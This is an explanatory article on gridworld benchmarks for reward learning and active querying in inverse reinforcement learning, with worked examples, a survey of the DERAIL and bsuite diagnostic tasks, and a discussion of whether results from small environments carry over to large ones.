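# Gridworld benchmarks for reward learning and active querying

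## What are gridworlds, reward learning and active querying?

A gridworld is a simulated environment made of square cells, in which an agent moves one cell at a time. Some cells are worth reaching, others carry a penalty for crossing, and walls may block the way. Machine learning researchers use gridworlds to test algorithms on problems small enough to solve exactly. Gridworlds are used heavily in reward learning, where an algorithm tries to infer what a person wants from their actions or answers. The result is a reward function, which defines the task by assigning a number to each state or action according to how good it is. In active querying, the algorithm also chooses what to ask the person next, because answering takes the person's time.

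People infer reward functions because it is hard to write them down. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that even inserting a peg using camera images needs a non-trivial reward function, and that most real tasks are far more complex. Few people who can drive a car could list everything a good driver trades off and weight each item correctly.

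### A world of eight cells

In *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Bajgar, Gould and colleagues (2025) tested their methods partly on a gridworld. The goal gives a reward of +100, each plain cell gives −1, and patches of mud, water and lava give penalties that the learner does not know. A smaller version, with two rows of four cells, can be worked out by hand. The agent starts at the bottom left and the goal is at the bottom right. The cell next to the start in the bottom row is mud, and the one after it is plain. The top row is all plain.

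Each cell is a *state*. The *actions* are up, down, left and right. The *dynamics* are the rules that determine which state follows when the agent takes an action in a state; here the agent moves in the direction it chooses, and stays put if it hits the edge. The reward function gives +100 for stepping onto the goal, which ends the episode, −1 for stepping onto a plain cell, and some number *m* for stepping into the mud. A *discount factor*, γ, shrinks later rewards. With γ = 0.9, a reward one step away counts for 90% of its value and a reward two steps away for 81%. States, actions, dynamics, reward function and discount factor together make up a *Markov decision process*, the standard mathematical description of such tasks. Most versions also specify where the agent may start.

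A *policy* is a rule that gives the action, or the probability of each action, in every state. Two policies make sense here. The direct route takes three moves through the mud and earns *m* − 0.9 + 81, or *m* + 80.1. The route along the top row avoids the mud but takes five moves, so the prize is discounted more and the total is about 62.2.

These totals are *Q-values*. The Q-value of an action in a state is the expected total discounted reward from taking that action and acting optimally afterwards. At the start, "right" has a Q-value of *m* + 80.1 and "up" has a Q-value of 62.2. If the mud gives a reward of −40, "right" has a Q-value of 40.1, which is 22.1 lower than that of "up". An agent that goes through the mud anyway has a *regret* of 22.1. Regret is the expected reward lost by following a given policy instead of the optimal one.

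### Running the problem backwards

Ordinary reinforcement learning finds a good policy for a given reward function. *Inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL) infers the reward function from the behaviour of an expert, meaning whoever or whatever demonstrates the task. Suppose an observer knows everything about the eight cells except *m*, and sees the expert take the top row. An expert who never errs would take that route only if *m* is below −17.9. The observer can therefore infer that the penalty for mud is more than about 18, but not whether it is 20 or 90, because the expert would take the same route in either case.

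The idea has roots in control engineering, where Rudolf Kalman studied essentially the same problem in 1964 under the name inverse optimal control. The computer scientist Stuart Russell introduced it to machine learning in his 1998 paper *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)*. In Russell's version, the task is to find the reward function that an agent is optimising, given measurements of its behaviour in a variety of circumstances and of its sensory inputs, along with a model of the environment.

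Two years later, Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, first characterised the whole set of reward functions for which a given policy is optimal. That set is large, and it always includes the function that assigns zero reward everywhere, under which any behaviour is optimal. To choose among these functions, they used a heuristic that favours the one that makes the observed policy outperform the alternatives by the largest margin. This turns the search into a linear program, which computers can solve efficiently. They tested the method on a gridworld, which Shaz-5's public reimplementation, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Experiments*, describes as a 5×5 grid where the agent travels from the lower left corner to the upper right and has a 30% chance of moving in a random direction at each step.

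### An expert who makes mistakes

Treating the expert as infallible makes the algebra easy and the method brittle, because one careless step can rule out the true reward function altogether. Most of the work on active querying therefore assumes a *Boltzmann-rational* expert, who picks better actions with exponentially higher probability:

$$P(a \mid s, r) = \frac{\exp(\beta\, Q^*(s,a))}{\sum_{a'} \exp(\beta\, Q^*(s,a'))}$$

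Here *Q\** is the Q-value under reward function *r*, and the sum runs over all actions available in state *s*. The coefficient β (some papers write α, η or *c*) sets how reliable the expert is. The expert acts at random when β = 0 and approaches optimal behavior as β grows.

β means nothing apart from the scale of the rewards. In the eight-cell world with *m* = −40, an expert with β = 2 prefers "up" to "right" by odds of e⁴⁴ to one, which amounts to never making that mistake. At β = 0.1 the same expert, choosing between those two actions, gets it right about nine times in ten. Lopes, Melo and Montesano (2009), in *Active Learning for Reward Estimation in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, note the consequence: multiplying all rewards by a constant leaves the best policy alone but changes how probable the observed behaviour looks.

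The exponential form is used partly for convenience, but *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) also gives a principled argument for it. Suppose a person settles for a choice that is, on average, within some margin of the best. Of all the probability distributions that fit this description, the Boltzmann distribution has the highest entropy, meaning that it assumes the least beyond the description itself. A wider margin corresponds to a lower β.

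The formula describes someone who knows the task but executes it imperfectly. As *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out, Boltzmann rationality models an inability to optimise the true reward and is not in itself a model of learning or exploration. If a newcomer tries the mud once to see how bad it is, a reward learner using this formula would take that as evidence that the person does not much mind mud.

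### Bayes' rule over rewards

Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, combined this kind of expert with Bayes' rule. The learner begins with a *prior*, a probability distribution over reward functions. After seeing a set *D* of states and the actions the expert took in them, it computes a *posterior*:

$$P(r \mid D) = \frac{P(r)\,\prod_{(s,a)\in D} P(a \mid s, r)}{P(D)}$$

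Multiplying the probabilities is valid only if the expert's policy stays the same throughout, so that the actions are independent given the reward function. Ramachandran and Amir explicitly assume this, and also that the expert is not exploring.

A junction shows the arithmetic. A prize lies either to the left or to the right, and the learner gives each possibility a probability of 0.5. Going towards the prize has a Q-value 1 higher than going away from it, and β = 2. If the prize is on the left, the expert goes left with probability e² / (e² + 1), which is 0.88. If it is on the right, the expert goes left by mistake with probability 0.12. One observed "left" therefore raises the learner's belief in "left" from 0.5 to

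0.5 × 0.88 / (0.5 × 0.88 + 0.5 × 0.12) = 0.88.

A second "left" raises the probability to 0.98. Each "left" multiplies the odds by e², about 7.4, and each "right" divides them by the same amount, so one of each returns the probability to 0.5.

The example also shows how strongly the learner's belief depends on β, which researchers in this area usually take as known. If the expert's real β were 0.5, a single "left" would justify a belief of only 0.62, but a learner that assumed β = 2 would still arrive at 0.88.

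For a full grid the calculation is harder. Getting from a reward function to its Q-values means solving the whole planning problem, and in principle the learner must do that for every reward function it considers. Ramachandran and Amir's sampling method steps between neighbouring reward functions and repairs the previous optimal policy instead of planning from scratch. Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, infer the Q-values first, because the journey from Q-values to rewards takes one line:

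$$r(s,a) = Q^*(s,a) - \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\big[\max_{a'} Q^*(s',a')\big]$$

In the eight-cell world, the highest Q-value in the mud cell is 89. The Q-value of "right" is *m* + 80.1, so subtracting 0.9 × 89 = 80.1 leaves *m*.

Bajgar and colleagues (2026) give two reasons to keep the posterior instead of the single best guess that many large-scale applications use. Several reward functions can explain the same behaviour even with unlimited demonstrations, and demonstrations are always limited. The posterior also has a more practical use in active querying, where a learner needs some measure of what it does not know before it can choose a useful question.

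### What a learner can ask

Lopes and colleagues brought active learning to IRL in 2009. In their procedure, the learner computes a posterior from the demonstrations it has, picks a state, asks the expert what to do there, adds the answer to the data and repeats. A formula called a *query rule* (often called an acquisition function in papers) scores the candidate states.

Some questions give the learner no information. In the eight-cell world, the expert's answer about the top right corner, directly above the goal, leaves the posterior over *m* unchanged, because none of the Q-values there depends on the mud. The same question at the start cell does provide information about *m*.

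The simplest query asks for a single action, but this can be an odd question for a person to answer. Bajgar and colleagues (2025) observe that a driver would find it more natural to drive for a while in a simulator than to label many unrelated snapshots. Their learner chooses a starting state, and the expert gives a whole demonstration from there. This demonstration is a *trajectory*, a sequence of states and actions, and it carries at least as much information as the answer to a single-action query at any one state along it.

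In a *comparison*, the learner shows two trajectories and the person picks the better one. Jeon and colleagues treat this as another Boltzmann-rational choice, with two options instead of several and the total reward of each trajectory in place of the Q-value. In their gridworld example, the person compares a path across a rug with a path around it. Choosing the path around rules out reward functions on which walking on the rug is good, but gives no information about the goal, because both paths reach it. A demonstration in the same grid rules out more reward functions, because the person could also have chosen a path that never reached the goal and did not. However, to learn from a demonstration, the learner has to guess what alternatives the person had in mind.

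The learner can also ask for a *critique* by showing a person one of its own trajectories and asking which stretches are good and which are bad. *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Brown, Cui and Niekum, 2019) uses both critiques and single-action queries, and points out that a critic only has to recognise good behaviour, not produce it. Corrections and emergency stops can also be read as preferences. Someone who presses the stop button has, in effect, preferred that the robot stand still from then on rather than do whatever it was about to do.

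*Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (Larian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compares how far several kinds of feedback narrow the set of possible reward functions in a small decision process. With five queries of each kind, demonstrations narrowed it most and emergency stops least. With unlimited data, comparisons narrowed it more than demonstrations. A demonstration constrains many choices at once, while a comparison adds a single constraint, but comparisons can eventually rank trajectories that no good demonstrator would produce. The five-query result counts a demonstration and a button press as equal, so it overstates the efficiency of demonstrations if they take the person much longer.

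In a more recent kind of query, the learner changes the environment. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) studies a setting in which the learner chooses the dynamics under which the expert demonstrates, from a fixed list. This makes sense when the environment is easy to change but expert demonstrations are hard to get. For example, a robotics lab can easily change an object's friction or mass, while every demonstration needs a skilled operator.

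### Knowing the reward and acting well

The best question to ask depends on the learner's purpose. Ramachandran and Amir distinguish two tasks. In *reward learning*, in the narrow sense, the learner tries to estimate the reward function as accurately as possible because the reward function is itself of interest. For example, a biologist may want to know what motivates a mouse in a maze. In *apprenticeship learning*, the learner uses what it has inferred to produce an *apprentice policy*, and the measure of success is that policy's regret under the true reward.

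Acting well generally takes less information. Ramachandran and Amir proved that a learner that only needs to maximize expected reward can replace the entire posterior with its mean and follow the optimal policy for that average reward function. This works because the value of any fixed policy is a weighted sum of the rewards it collects, so averaging over reward functions gives the same answer as averaging over values. The average may not be enough where mistakes are dangerous. Bajgar and colleagues' 2025 method instead looks for a policy whose expected return is, with high probability, within a set margin of the best possible.

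The mud example shows how far the two aims can diverge. Suppose the prior on *m* is uniform between −100 and 0, as Bajgar and colleagues assumed for their obstacles in 2025, and ignore expert error for now. The mean is −50, so an apprentice with no data takes the top row. This route has an 18% chance of being wrong, and its expected regret is about 1.6. If the learner then asks for one demonstration from the start cell, the apprentice can copy whichever route the expert takes. Its regret from that cell falls to zero, so more queries can't improve apprenticeship from this start.

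If the expert took the top row, however, *m* could still be anywhere between −100 and −17.9, so a learner trying to infer the reward has ruled out less than a fifth of the original range. It needs a situation in which mud penalties of 20 and 90 lead to different behaviour, and no cell in this grid provides one if the expert never errs. Adding a third row and a wall that lengthens the detour to seven moves would shift the break-even point to about −31.6, and the expert's choice in the new grid would narrow the range again.

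## Why do researchers test reward learning on small grids first?

In the eight-cell world, a researcher can calculate exactly how much reward an apprentice loses by wading through the mud, because the researcher chose the reward for mud before hiding it from the learner. Researchers can't do this when the expert is human, because they have no record of the person's preferences. If a learner concludes from someone's driving that hard braking is worth −3, they have nothing to check that number against. Good driving by the apprentice would not confirm the number either, since different rewards can produce the same behavior, just as mud penalties of 20 and 90 lead to the same route.

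Any simulator with a scoring rule, including most video games, provides a known reward to check the learner against, but a small grid also allows exact planning. The computer guesses a value for every state, then repeatedly replaces each guess with the highest total available from any action, counting the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state. Each sweep over the grid shrinks the largest error by at least the factor γ, so with γ = 0.9, a hundred sweeps leave less than a thirty-thousandth of the original error. In a large environment, researchers have to approximate the best policy, usually with a neural network, so a learner that performs badly may have inferred the wrong reward or planned badly for the right one. Exact planning on a small grid rules out the second explanation.

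A gridworld is also a Markov decision process written out as a table, so theorems about such processes apply to it directly. Most standard benchmarks, including the popular collection of Atari games, lack a precise mapping to the mathematics that describes reinforcement learning problems, according to *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research* (2025). *From Pixels to Digital Agents* (2026), a survey of environments, places gridworlds among the early "toy problems" for verifying theoretical convergence, meaning that an algorithm reaches the right answer given enough data.

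The researcher can also use the table of Q-values to simulate the expert. Answering a query means putting the values into the Boltzmann formula and drawing an action at random with the resulting probabilities, which takes a tiny fraction of a second. A person who answered one question every ten seconds would need about 28 hours for 10,000 answers, and would probably get worse over that time. The simulated expert's β is known and constant, and the researcher can test two query rules on exactly the same expert.

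Expert answers are easy to get and planning is fast on a small grid, so researchers can repeat an experiment in hundreds of random worlds. A single run can make a query rule look good by luck, for example if the mud happens to lie next to the start. The uncertainty in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of runs, so going from 10 runs to 100 makes it about three times smaller. In *Revisiting Rainbow*, Obando-Ceron and Castro (2020) found that on four small control tasks in ordinary reinforcement learning, 10 runs gave confidence intervals too wide to support any conclusion, while 100 runs gave tight ones for little extra computation. They note that so many runs would be impractical in most large environments.

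### Planning again for every candidate reward

Bayesian IRL has its own reason to start small, which is the cost of solving a planning problem for every candidate reward function. The number of candidates also grows with the number of unknown rewards. Lopes and colleagues cite a result of Ramachandran and Amir for a sampler that represents the posterior by a collection of reward functions. To keep the estimation error within ε, the sampler needs on the order of

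$$M^2 \log(1/\varepsilon)$$

samples, where *M* is the number of reward parameters. If the only unknowns are the penalties for mud, water and lava, *M* is 3 and *M*² is 9. If each cell of a 10×10 grid has its own unknown reward, *M* is 100 and *M*² is 10,000.

That result assumes that no reward is larger than 1/*M* in absolute value. Dividing all the rewards by a constant achieves this, but it is not always acceptable, because it changes the posterior. Without rescaling, the requirement grows roughly as

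$$M^6 e^{2M} \log(1/\varepsilon).$$

Going from 10 parameters to 20 multiplies the first formula's sample count by 4 and the second's by about 30 billion. These counts guarantee the accuracy, but a sampler may need fewer in practice.

Active querying multiplies the computation further, because the posterior changes after every answer. In a modest hypothetical experiment with 1,000 sampled reward functions, 50 queries and 100 random worlds, testing one query rule means solving five million planning problems. On one machine, that takes under an hour and a half if each problem takes a millisecond, but nine and a half years if each takes a minute.

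For larger problems, Lopes and colleagues propose a shortcut in which the learner first finds a reward function that explains the data well, then samples only near it. This works if the posterior has one peak. If quite different reward functions explain the demonstrations equally well, the learner samples near one of them and misses the rest, which is a serious fault in a method meant to measure uncertainty. On a small grid, researchers can check such an approximate posterior against a near-exact one.

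### DERAIL and the idea of a unit test

By 2020, researchers often tested reward learning in complex environments such as simulated robotics. Freire, Gleave and colleagues (2020) argued in *DERAIL* that these benchmarks were slow and unreliable, and that researchers couldn't tell from a poor score what had gone wrong. They borrowed software engineering's distinction between end-to-end tests, which run a whole program as a user would, and unit tests, which each check one small piece. Unit tests are less realistic, but they are fast and they locate the fault.

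Their suite was, to their knowledge, the first set of diagnostic environments for reward learning and for *imitation learning*, in which an algorithm copies an expert's behaviour with or without inferring a reward. They proposed three criteria. *Isolation* means that each task tests one capability or one known failure. *Parsimony* means that each task is as simple as possible, so that many algorithms can run on it many times. *Coverage* means that the suite as a whole tests a broad range of capabilities. Narrow, simple tasks each cover little, so the suite needs a fair number of them.

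| Task | Set-up | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| RiskyPath | Four states. A safe path reaches the goal in two steps. A shortcut reaches it half the time and otherwise leads to a reward of −100. | Handling chance |
| EarlyTerm+ and EarlyTerm− | Three states. The agent can move back and forth or end the episode. Every state gives +1 in the first version and −1 in the second. | Bias towards long or short episodes |
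| NoisyObs | A 5×5 grid. The agent starts in a corner and must stay at the centre. It observes its coordinates and 20 random numbers. | Ignoring irrelevant inputs |
| Branching | Ten choices in a row, with two options each. One mistake leads to a dead end. | Exploration |
| Parabola | The agent moves sideways at constant speed and adjusts its height to follow a random curve. | Continuous actions |
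| LargestSum | The agent sees 50 numbers and picks the half with the larger sum. | Many inputs |
| InitShift | A tree with two levels of choices. The expert starts at the root and the learner starts on the left branch. | A changed starting point |
| ProcGoal | A large grid with a random start and a random goal nearby. | Unfamiliar states |
| Sort | The agent sorts four numbers by swapping pairs. | Learning to compare |

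Only NoisyObs and ProcGoal are gridworlds. Most of the other tasks are even smaller decision problems, but they share the advantages of a known reward and an expert that is easy to obtain. Freire and colleagues ran each algorithm 15 times per task, for 500,000 steps each, and scaled the results so that a random policy scores 0 and the expert scores 1. They mostly kept each implementation's default settings, so a low score may sometimes reflect a bad setting rather than a bad algorithm.

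RiskyPath is a task that exposes a known theoretical flaw in maximum entropy IRL, a widely used method from 2008. The method assumes that the expert chooses whole trajectories, with exponentially higher probability for those with more reward. That makes sense if the expert controls what happens, but the expert can't control whether the shortcut in RiskyPath succeeds. Maximum entropy IRL performed poorly on this task, while maximum causal entropy IRL, a later version that accounts for chance, did well.

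The EarlyTerm tasks exposed a subtler problem in *generative adversarial imitation learning* (GAIL). GAIL trains one network to tell the learner's behaviour from the expert's and rewards the learner for behaviour that the network mistakes for the expert's. Many implementations of such methods wrongly give a value of zero to whatever follows the end of an episode. The agent then has a reason to prolong episodes if the learned rewards are all positive, and to end them early if they are all negative. Freire and colleagues tested three public implementations of GAIL. Two matched the expert when long episodes were better but did worse than random when short ones were better, and the third did the reverse.

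This *termination bias* can mislead a researcher who uses only bigger benchmarks. In CartPole, a standard task, the agent earns one point for every step it keeps a pole balanced on a cart, so a bias towards long episodes raises its score even if the algorithm has learned nothing from the demonstrations.

The implementations differed in other ways too. One version of GAIL scored well below the other two on NoisyObs, Parabola, LargestSum and ProcGoal. One of the two implementations of adversarial IRL, a related algorithm, came close to the expert on Parabola, and the other did worse than random. A published comparison between GAIL and another algorithm may therefore depend on which implementations the researchers used.

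InitShift shows why the type of query matters. In this tree environment, the expert always heads for the best leaf, which is on the right, but the learner can reach only the leaves on the left. The demonstrations don't show which of the left leaves is better, so the methods that relied on them failed. Some did worse than random because they had learned to value the action the expert always took. A learner that asked for comparisons between its own trajectories solved the task easily.

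### A learner that stopped asking useful questions

The suite included *deep reinforcement learning from human preferences*, a popular 2017 method that infers a reward function from comparisons of short clips of behaviour. In this experiment, the true reward decided each comparison instead of a person. The method scored lower on Branching than algorithms that learned from demonstrations, which could copy the correct path. A random policy makes all ten choices correctly about once in 1,024 attempts, and until the learner does so, it has no good trajectory to include in a comparison.

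Freire and colleagues suspected a more general fault. The clips come from the learner's current policy, which is trained to maximise the reward the learner currently predicts. If the policy first reaches an excellent state halfway through training, the predicted reward there is arbitrary, because no comparison has included that state. It is probably lower than the prediction for some decent state the learner has already found. Training then steers the policy away from the excellent state, so later comparisons don't include it and the error remains.

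Results on a 7×7 version of NoisyObs gave some support to this explanation. When the researchers increased the number of random inputs from 5 to 50, the average score rose even though the task was harder, but with 500 inputs it fell. They conjecture that some noise keeps the policy from settling too early, while too much makes the reward hard to recover.

They then tried three fixes:

- *Slower policy learning.* The policy stays varied for longer. This improved results on Branching only modestly.
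- *Occasional random actions.* When generating clips for comparison, the agent acts at random 10% of the time. This gave the most stable results, with scores similar to or well above the original on every task.
- *A bonus for novelty.* The agent earns extra reward for states and actions that are rare in past comparisons. This helped on Branching and LargestSum but did badly on Parabola and ProcGoal, probably because the agent explored too much in their large state spaces.

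A single benchmark score would have combined the novelty bonus's benefit and harm. The small tasks showed them separately, and took little enough compute to try three ideas at once. However, Freire and colleagues tested the fixes only on the suite that had revealed the problem. Their results don't show whether 10% random actions would help a robot learn from real people, and random actions are riskier when the robot can break something.

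### Do small environments give the same answers as large ones?

The best evidence on this comes from ordinary reinforcement learning, where the agent receives the true reward as it acts. It applies to reward learning only by analogy, but the analogy is fairly close because reward learners use the same planning algorithms.

Before DERAIL, *Behaviour Suite for Reinforcement Learning* (Osband, Doron and colleagues, 2019) introduced bsuite, a set of small experiments that it also likens to unit tests. Each environment runs in under 30 minutes on an ordinary processor, and a full evaluation of one standard agent cost less than $6 at the cloud prices of the time. The bsuite criteria resemble DERAIL's but also say that an experiment should be *scalable*, so that researchers can watch what happens as the problem grows.

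Osband and colleagues' "deep sea" experiment is a gridworld with *N* rows and *N* columns. The agent starts at the top left and drops one row per step, moving left or right. Each move to the right carries a small penalty, but moving right every time earns a large reward at the end. An agent that acts at random finds that reward with probability 2⁻ᴺ, or once in 1,024 episodes at *N* = 10 and about once in a million billion at *N* = 50. They ran three agents on grids of various sizes up to *N* = 50. Only one, designed for exploration, continued to learn as the grid grew. The gap between the agents would have been much less obvious if they had tested only the smallest grid.

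Trends can also break without warning. In another experiment, the agent had to remember one piece of information for *N* steps. An agent with a memory did no better than chance beyond *N* = 30, because its training procedure reached back exactly 30 steps, but it did well up to that point, so tests that stopped at *N* = 25 would have missed the failure.

Obando-Ceron and Castro asked more directly whether small experiments would have led to the same conclusions as a famous large one. *Rainbow* is a 2018 agent that added six improvements to the *deep Q-network* (DQN), a neural network that estimates Q-values. Its creators tested it on 57 Atari games, which Obando-Ceron and Castro estimated took 34,200 hours on a specialised processor. The pair repeated the analysis on four classic control tasks, where training took under two hours per task on an ordinary processor, and on five miniature Atari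 games played on 10×10 grids.

The main conclusion, that combining all the improvements gave the best agent overall, held on the small tasks. The original study had also found a clear benefit from *distributional* learning, which predicts the whole range of possible returns instead of the average. But on some of the small tasks, adding it to DQN made performance worse, and on others, removing it from Rainbow made performance better.

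They also made a new finding on the small tasks. DQN normally trains with a formula that limits the influence of large errors, but plain squared error worked much better in every small environment. They then compared the two on 60 full Atari games. Squared error with Adam, a newer training algorithm, beat the original combination on the great majority of games, though the original formula still tended to win with the older algorithm. This is better evidence than the repeat of Rainbow, where they knew the answer in advance, because the small result came first and the large test could have contradicted it.

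*Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2020) describes a harder test, in which a computer searched for a new learning rule using only toy environments, most of them small enough to write out as tables. The resulting rule worked reasonably well on Atari games, which were not used in the search. It did worse overall than a standard human-designed algorithm, though better on a few games. Its performance on Atari improved significantly when the training set included chains of states in which rewards arrive late, so a small environment seems to be useful to the extent that it contains the difficulty that matters in the large one.

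Newer work is less encouraging. In *On the Limits of Tabular Hardness Metrics for Deep RL*, Conserva, Sasso and Rauber (2025) tested whether the theory of what makes small problems difficult also predicts difficulty for neural networks. They tried to predict DQN's cumulative regret on small grids and on simplified Atari games with millions of states, using measures such as the number of steps between the most distant states and how much worse the wrong actions are than the right one. Across all environments, the measures explained only 9% of the variation. The form of the input was a large part of the reason. The measures explained 60% of the variation when DQN received a list of numbers describing the state, and 30% when it received images.

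In their results, Q-learning with a plain table beat DQN on small grids, but DQN won on the large games, and the table-based method failed to solve one of those games in the time allowed. Ranking the two methods on the grids alone would have given the wrong order for the games.

Rankings can also change while the environment stays the same. Korkmaz (2026), in *Principled Analysis of Deep Reinforcement Learning Evaluation and Design Paradigms*, compared algorithms on Atari after 100,000 interactions and after as many as 200 million frames. With little data, a simple network design from 2016 had a median score of 0.23, where 0 is random play and 1 is human level. Three distributional methods, which do better with plenty of data, had medians between 0.05 and 0.09, although one of them was slightly ahead by mean score. Korkmaz attributes the change in ranking to richer models needing more data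 to fit. The same effect might explain why distributional learning sometimes hurt performance in Obando-Ceron and Castro's small tasks, although neither study tested that.

Together, these studies support using small environments to find faults and to suggest hypotheses about large ones. They give much less support to expecting rankings of methods on a grid to hold elsewhere, particularly when the methods differ in how they represent the world or how much data they need.

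### The case against easy tests

Critics worry more about what a research field rewards than about any single grid result. In *A Survey of Imitation Learning Methods, Environments and Metrics*, Gavenski, Meneguzzi and colleagues (2024) call simple tasks with little variety *validation environments*. They accept these as a first check, but found that several studies use nothing else. Of the 66 environments in their survey, six accounted for more than 80% of all uses, and five of those six were validation environments.

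They also describe how an agent can pass such a test without learning the task. Because every episode starts in nearly the same way, the agent can get an excellent score by steering towards a state it recognises from the teacher's demonstrations and then replaying what the teacher did, but this stops working when something changes.

Some Bayesian reward learning methods solve a new planning problem for every candidate reward. On a grid of 100 cells, each solution takes a moment, so tests there don't reveal that the method would need too much computation on a larger task. Fast tests also let a researcher try dozens of versions of a query rule, each on hundreds of worlds, and publish the one that did best. Averaging over random worlds reduces the effect of a lucky layout, but if the same generator produced all the worlds, the rule may still be fitted to that generator.

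Large benchmarks have this problem too. Korkmaz points out that the standard low-data Atari benchmark uses games its creators chose partly because their own algorithm, or Rainbow, did well on them. Large tests also take so long that researchers run few repetitions, which makes luck harder to rule out. The sensible response is to strengthen small tests by using several grid sizes, reporting computing time, and adding a larger environment that was not used to design the method. Obando-Ceron and Castro's squared-error result is persuasive because it held up in such an environment.

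A more common defence is that grids serve as a filter. A method that can't recover the reward in a world of 25 cells, with a perfect model and a cooperative expert, is unlikely to recover it on a road, where many of those assumptions fail. This is a good argument for testing methods that claim to compute a correct posterior, since they should be correct on small problems too, but it is weaker for methods built around neural networks. In Conserva and colleagues' experiments, a grid filter would have ruled out DQN with image input, which never found the best policy on "frozen lake", a grid of fewer than 100 states, but was the better choice on games with millions of states.

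## How is a gridworld experiment built and scored?

The designer of a gridworld experiment chooses the grid's size, the movement noise, the layout of rewards, the starting and final cells, the expert, the number of repetitions, and the formula that turns the results into a score. Several of these choices can change which method scores best, so the design affects whether the experiment eliminates the right methods.

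### Size and movement noise

Published grids range from Ng and Russell's 25 cells to the 1,024 cells in *Probabilistic inverse reinforcement learning in unknown environments* (2013). Larger grids usually take more computation. When Bajgar and colleagues tested their query rules, updating the posterior after each answer took about five seconds on a 6×6 grid with three unknown rewards. On a 10×10 grid with 100 unknown rewards, where they also drew five times as many samples, each update took about five minutes.

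Discounting shrinks distant rewards, so a larger grid does not necessarily require longer planning. With γ = 0.9, a reward 20 steps away counts for 12% of its value, and one at the opposite corner of a 32×32 grid, 62 steps away, counts for about 0.15%. To test long-range planning, a designer has to raise γ along with the grid size.

Movement noise is the chance that the agent moves at random instead of in the direction it chose. Ng and Russell set it at 30%, as did the 2013 study, and Bajgar and colleagues set it at 10%. Noise makes planning harder, but it can make rewards easier to infer. In the eight-cell world, which has no noise, mud penalties of 20 and 90 lead to the same route. Suppose instead that 10% of moves are random, with four directions and staying put all equally likely. An agent beside the mud then has a 2% chance of slipping in at each step, which lowers its expected reward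 by 0.4 if the penalty is 20 and by 1.8 if it is 90. An expert who has to pass a lot of mud has more reason to keep away from it when the penalty is 90, so the route gives some evidence of how large the penalty is.

### Where the rewards go

Ng and Russell's 5×5 grid has a single goal in the far corner. The learner receives the expert's complete policy and the dynamics, so the grid tests whether a method can pick a sensible reward function from the many that fit that policy. Shaz-5 also describes a continuous version, in which the agent's position is a pair of coordinates between 0 and 1 and each move covers a distance of 0.2, plus noise.

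Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assumed that the reward is a weighted sum of known *features* (measurable properties of a state). Their gridworld groups neighbouring cells into square blocks, and each block is one feature, so all its cells share a reward. This design tests whether a learner can generalise from one cell to its neighbours. *Teaching Inverse Reinforcement Learners via Features and Demonstrations* (2018) uses it on a 20×20 grid with 2×2 blocks, which leaves 100 unknown weights for 400 cells. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Conditional Choice Probabilities* (2017), each of 64 blocks has a 10% chance of a reward between 0 and 1 and otherwise has none, so only about six blocks have a reward.

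In grids with random features, similar cells need not be neighbours. Brown and colleagues gave each cell of an 8×8 grid 48 random features and drew random weights for them, so the learner has to combine evidence from cells that each contain a different mixture of features. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Summary Data* (2017) describes a version that is easier to picture, a 13×13 grid with three kinds of terrain. Each kind consists of 13 randomly placed walls, which can overlap. The agent starts at a random cell on the edge and heads for a goal in the centre.

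Bajgar and colleagues also used 8×8 and 10×10 grids with an independent random reward in every cell, mostly between −10 and 10. Because the rewards are independent, the learner has as many unknowns as there are cells. This makes inference hard, but it is an odd way to model a task. *On the Performance of Maximum Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2012) objects that random rewards often produce problems with little structure. One of its own grids instead rewards only the goal and the cells along certain paths to it.

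A terrain grid has far fewer unknowns than cells. The 6×6 grid with mud, water and lava has three unknown penalties, one for each terrain, and the learner knows each cell's terrain. It tests whether the learner can find the few places where the expert's choice depends on those penalties. Bajgar and colleagues added a "jail" cell with no exit to expose a flaw in one earlier query rule. Other grids target particular weaknesses. Objectworld makes the reward depend on distances to coloured objects, some mazes change their walls between training and testing, and Lavaland introduces a terrain that was absent when the designer wrote the reward.

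Active querying can look more or less worthwhile depending on how densely rewards fill the grid. When Brown and colleagues asked for critiques on grids with 48 features, their query rule did only modestly better than random querying. They thought random queries were also informative there because the features and rewards were dense. The gap was much wider on a grid with sparse features and rewards and only a few informative starting cells. On a similar grid, random querying needed 3.45 times as many demonstrations as their rule to bring the worst-case loss below 0.01. They designed these last two grids to favour careful querying, so the results show that a large advantage is possible but not how common it is.

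### Where episodes start and end

The starting cells determine which parts of the grid matter. Bajgar and colleagues' 10×10 grid had only two starting cells, so an apprentice could act perfectly without knowing most of the rewards. They tested two forms of one query rule on it. The form that gave more weight to cells the apprentice was likely to visit reached zero regret by the 50th query, while the unweighted form lagged behind with the competing rules. On the 8×8 grid, where every cell was an equally likely start, the best rules performed about the same. The two grids also differed in size and in the expert's β, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of the starting cells. The comparison between the two forms on the 10×10 grid is better controlled because only the weighting changed.

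Terminal cells end the episode. In the random-reward grids, each cell had a 10% chance of being terminal, and the tenth of cells with the highest rewards were terminal too. These high-reward cells were meant as goals, but an optimal agent sometimes avoids them. For example, a terminal cell with reward 8 gives that reward only once, while staying forever on an ordinary cell with reward 1 gives a total of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + ... = 10 when the discount factor γ is 0.9. A learner that assumed the expert's favourite cell had the highest reward would be wrong in this case.

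### The simulated expert

Bajgar and colleagues used β = 2 on the 8×8 grid and β = 4 on the other two. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators* (2024) covers a wider range of skill by drawing β at random from ranges with upper limits between 0.4 and 5. The effect of β depends on the scale of the rewards, so these numbers are hard to compare across grids. Reporting how often the expert chose the best action would be more informative.

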